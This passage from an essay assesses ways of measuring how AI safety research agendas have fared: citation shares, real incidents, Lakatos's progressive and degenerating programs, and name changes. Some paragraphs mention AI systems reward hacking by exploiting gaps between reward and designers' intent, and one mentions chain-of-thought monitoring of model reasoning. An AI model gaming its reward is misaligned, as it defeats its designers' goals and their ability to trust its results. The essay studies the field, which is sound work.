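Suppose a paper receives 100 citations in its best year and 50 four years later, so its half-life is four years. If the field grows by 20 percent a year, it is about twice as large after four years, and the paper's share of all citations has fallen to 24 percent of its peak. Measured by share, its half-life is just under two years. Even a paper that receives 100 citations every year loses half its share in 3.8 years.

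Even after this correction, citations can overstate how much researchers still follow a plan. Researchers often cite a famous paper in their first paragraph to show what field they work in. They may also cite it for a term whose meaning has since changed, such as "scalable oversight", or for an idea they use for another purpose. *Can You Undo It?*, for example, cites relative reachability but uses reversibility to sort agents' actions, not to build a general impact penalty.

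Citation counts also include citations by critics. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, cite the 2016 paper to argue that its categories leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. Databases also count citations for the whole paper rather than for each problem in it, so a study of reward hacking makes "Concrete Problems" look more active without adding anything to research on side effects.

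Researchers can reduce these errors by reading a random sample of the citing papers. Suppose 600 papers cite an agenda in a year, and 15 out of a sample of 100 use one of its methods. Then probably around 90 of the 600 do, with a likely range of about 50 to 130.

Citation counts can also understate how well an idea has survived, because people stop citing an idea once everyone uses it. Engineers who train a reward model have no reason to mention a 2016 paragraph on reward pretraining. A low count could therefore mean either that a component became ordinary practice or that people forgot it.

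Counts of papers on a topic have similar problems. They depend on the search terms, and the Shallow Review's compilers found that some academics write about "steerability" where others write about alignment. A high count also doesn't mean that a problem is closer to a solution. One reader objected to the whole census because its length might fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The compilers kept it, but the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warned that "activity is not the same as progress".

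### Comparison with real incidents

The methods described so far judge a plan by what researchers did with it. Raji and Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute, instead compared the 2016 paper with real failures. They found cases that seemed to fit its definitions of safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight, and asked whether those definitions captured the main causes. This method produces a list of causes that a plan overlooks.

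Their examples of unsafe exploration are two fatal car crashes. A company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to collect data is exploring at other people's risk. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, who should have stepped in, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a system for checking on operators but rarely used it, and federal investigators criticized the company's "inadequate safety culture".

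In a 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken control at any time but relied too much on the system and didn't understand its limits. In both cases, a technical safety feature existed and worked, but people did not use it as its designers expected.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. The harm came from a decision about how to develop the product, not from an AI agent pursuing its goal carelessly, and the company benefited while its customers bore the risk. Raji and Dobbe make the same point about the poorly paid workers who label disturbing images for training data.

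Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment on evidence from only four patients with the disease. This explains the project's failure less convincingly, because the drug appeared in 2018 and the hospital had dropped Watson by 2017.

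They conclude that researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory, test their categories against real cases, and consider a system's effects on everyone, not only whether it does what its designers intended. Later events support much of this. Companies have repeatedly graded models' written reasoning by accident, an error of practice that no theory of reward would have prevented. Bengio and colleagues also found that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents if companies had had more reason to use them. Dobbe returned to the theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

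However, the comparison has serious gaps as a measure of how well the 2016 paper has aged. Raji and Dobbe selected a few cases that fit their purpose, so the cases can't show how often the paper's categories miss the main cause. They left out reward hacking and distributional shift, the two problems that became most important for language models, although the Tesla crash could partly be a case of distributional shift if the car's training included few white trucks against a bright sky. All the cases are also older than ChatGPT.

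In a stronger version of this test, two coders would take a random sample of incidents from a public database and decide whether the plan's categories cover the main cause of each. If the categories covered 30 out of 50 incidents, the true share for the whole database would probably lie between 46 and 74 percent. The test would still include only the kinds of harm that have already happened. MIRI's researchers wrote about smarter-than-human AI, so a lack of incidents involving such systems is no evidence against their agenda.

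### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) wanted a way to tell whether a line of research was still making progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his theory as a radical revision of Karl Popper's rule for separating science from non-science. Lakatos judged whole research programs, not single theories. A program has a "hard core" of commitments that its members won't give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when results go against the program. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

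Applying this test to a safety agenda means identifying its core, listing its revisions in order, and checking what each one predicted. Research on reward hacking does well on this test. Its core idea is that a system will exploit any difference between the reward and what its designers want. Amodei and colleagues used this idea to predict that hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and it did, in systems very different from any they knew. The newer claim that varied training favors reward-seeking is also a prediction researchers can check.

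Debate is harder to judge. Obfuscated arguments were a serious setback, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by requiring that an honest argument be stable. So far this is a repair, but it would become progress in Lakatos's sense if someone trained AI debaters and found that honest ones won with stable arguments and lost with fragile ones, as the theory suggests.

Work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 looks more like degeneration. The team at Google DeepMind spent much of that year making reconstructions more accurate, but could not say afterwards what the improvement had made possible. Sparse autoencoders were expected to be better at detecting harmful requests in new kinds of prompts, but when the team tested this, a simpler method did better.

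*AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic* applies the test to the idea of artificial general intelligence. It argues that people can't agree on what "AGI" means because they keep changing the definition to match what current systems do, and that this is a symptom of a degenerating program. The post concludes that much safety research is aimed at a target that keeps changing. This criticism is fair for plans that depend on a threshold called AGI, but it has little force against work on a problem such as reward hacking, which researchers can observe in a coding agent without deciding whether the agent is generally intelligent.

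One objection to judging safety agendas this way is that an agenda is mainly a plan for making something work, and a method such as a sandbox can be valuable without predicting anything. Another is that a successful plan may destroy the evidence in its favor. If researchers warn of a disaster and companies prevent it, nobody can observe whether the warning was correct.

Lakatos's test also puts plans for AI that doesn't exist yet at a disadvantage. MIRI's agenda made few predictions that anyone could check on the systems of its time, so it would look stagnant by this test whether it was right or wrong. And Lakatos accepted that a degenerating program can recover, so funders can't use his test to decide when to give up on one, which they need to know.

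Even the people involved may not agree on what the core is. Yudkowsky and Barnett disagreed about whether an argument from 2007 concerned what a machine knows about human values or what it prefers. If Yudkowsky is right, language models don't affect the argument, but if Barnett is right about what MIRI's researchers believed, those researchers have had to give up part of it. The test works best on a narrow component whose authors wrote down what they expected.

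### Hindsight, silence and changing names

Hindsight affects all these methods. A coder in 2026 knows about RLHF and can easily recognize it in the 2016 paragraph on reward pretraining. But the same paragraph mentions inverse reinforcement learning, and a reader at the time could not have known which approach would win. A coder in 2017 might have marked down any plan that didn't suit game-playing systems. Daniel Filan, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, recalled that many people had expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, and wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models.

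Before they look for evidence, coders can limit this bias by writing down what a component would lead them to expect. They can also code the same plan as of several years, such as 2018, 2022 and 2026, using only what people knew in each year. They should judge separately whether a guess was reasonable and whether it came true.

Unpublished work mainly makes it harder to judge whether a plan is dormant. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which draws on interviews with 17 experts, reports that many of the field's ideas are "not written down anywhere" and come up only in conversation. Interviews can recover some of these ideas, but they are incomplete too. Many of the 17 experts criticized MIRI, and nobody from MIRI was available to reply. Companies also have commercial and security reasons to keep results private, and researchers everywhere are less likely to publish failed experiments. The public record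 therefore probably understates how many ideas people have tried and dropped.

A plan can change while keeping its name, so comparing names can miss revisions. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* cites Grietzer and Jha, who want to retire the word "alignment" because it covers six different problems, from preventing an AI takeover to making AI good at the tasks people give it. Comparing names can also suggest that work has stopped when it continues. The review lists "the name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'" among inactive work. When a reader asked whether the team itself had gone too, one of the compilers replied that the agenda continued elsewhere, and the reader agreed.

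A coder can avoid some of these mistakes by searching for a description of how a method works and what it is for, instead of its name, but the description has to be precise. The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* lists "externalised reasoning oversight" at Anthropic, which meant training models to write out their actual reasoning in English and penalizing reasoning that looked dangerous. A year later, the compilers moved it to a list of agendas without public results. In 2025, reading models' reasoning became one of the field's most promising methods under the name "chain-of-thought monitoring", but its supporters advised developers not to penalize what they read. A coder who searched for the old name would call the idea dormant, one who searched for the general method would call it live, and one who looked for the penalty would call it superseded.
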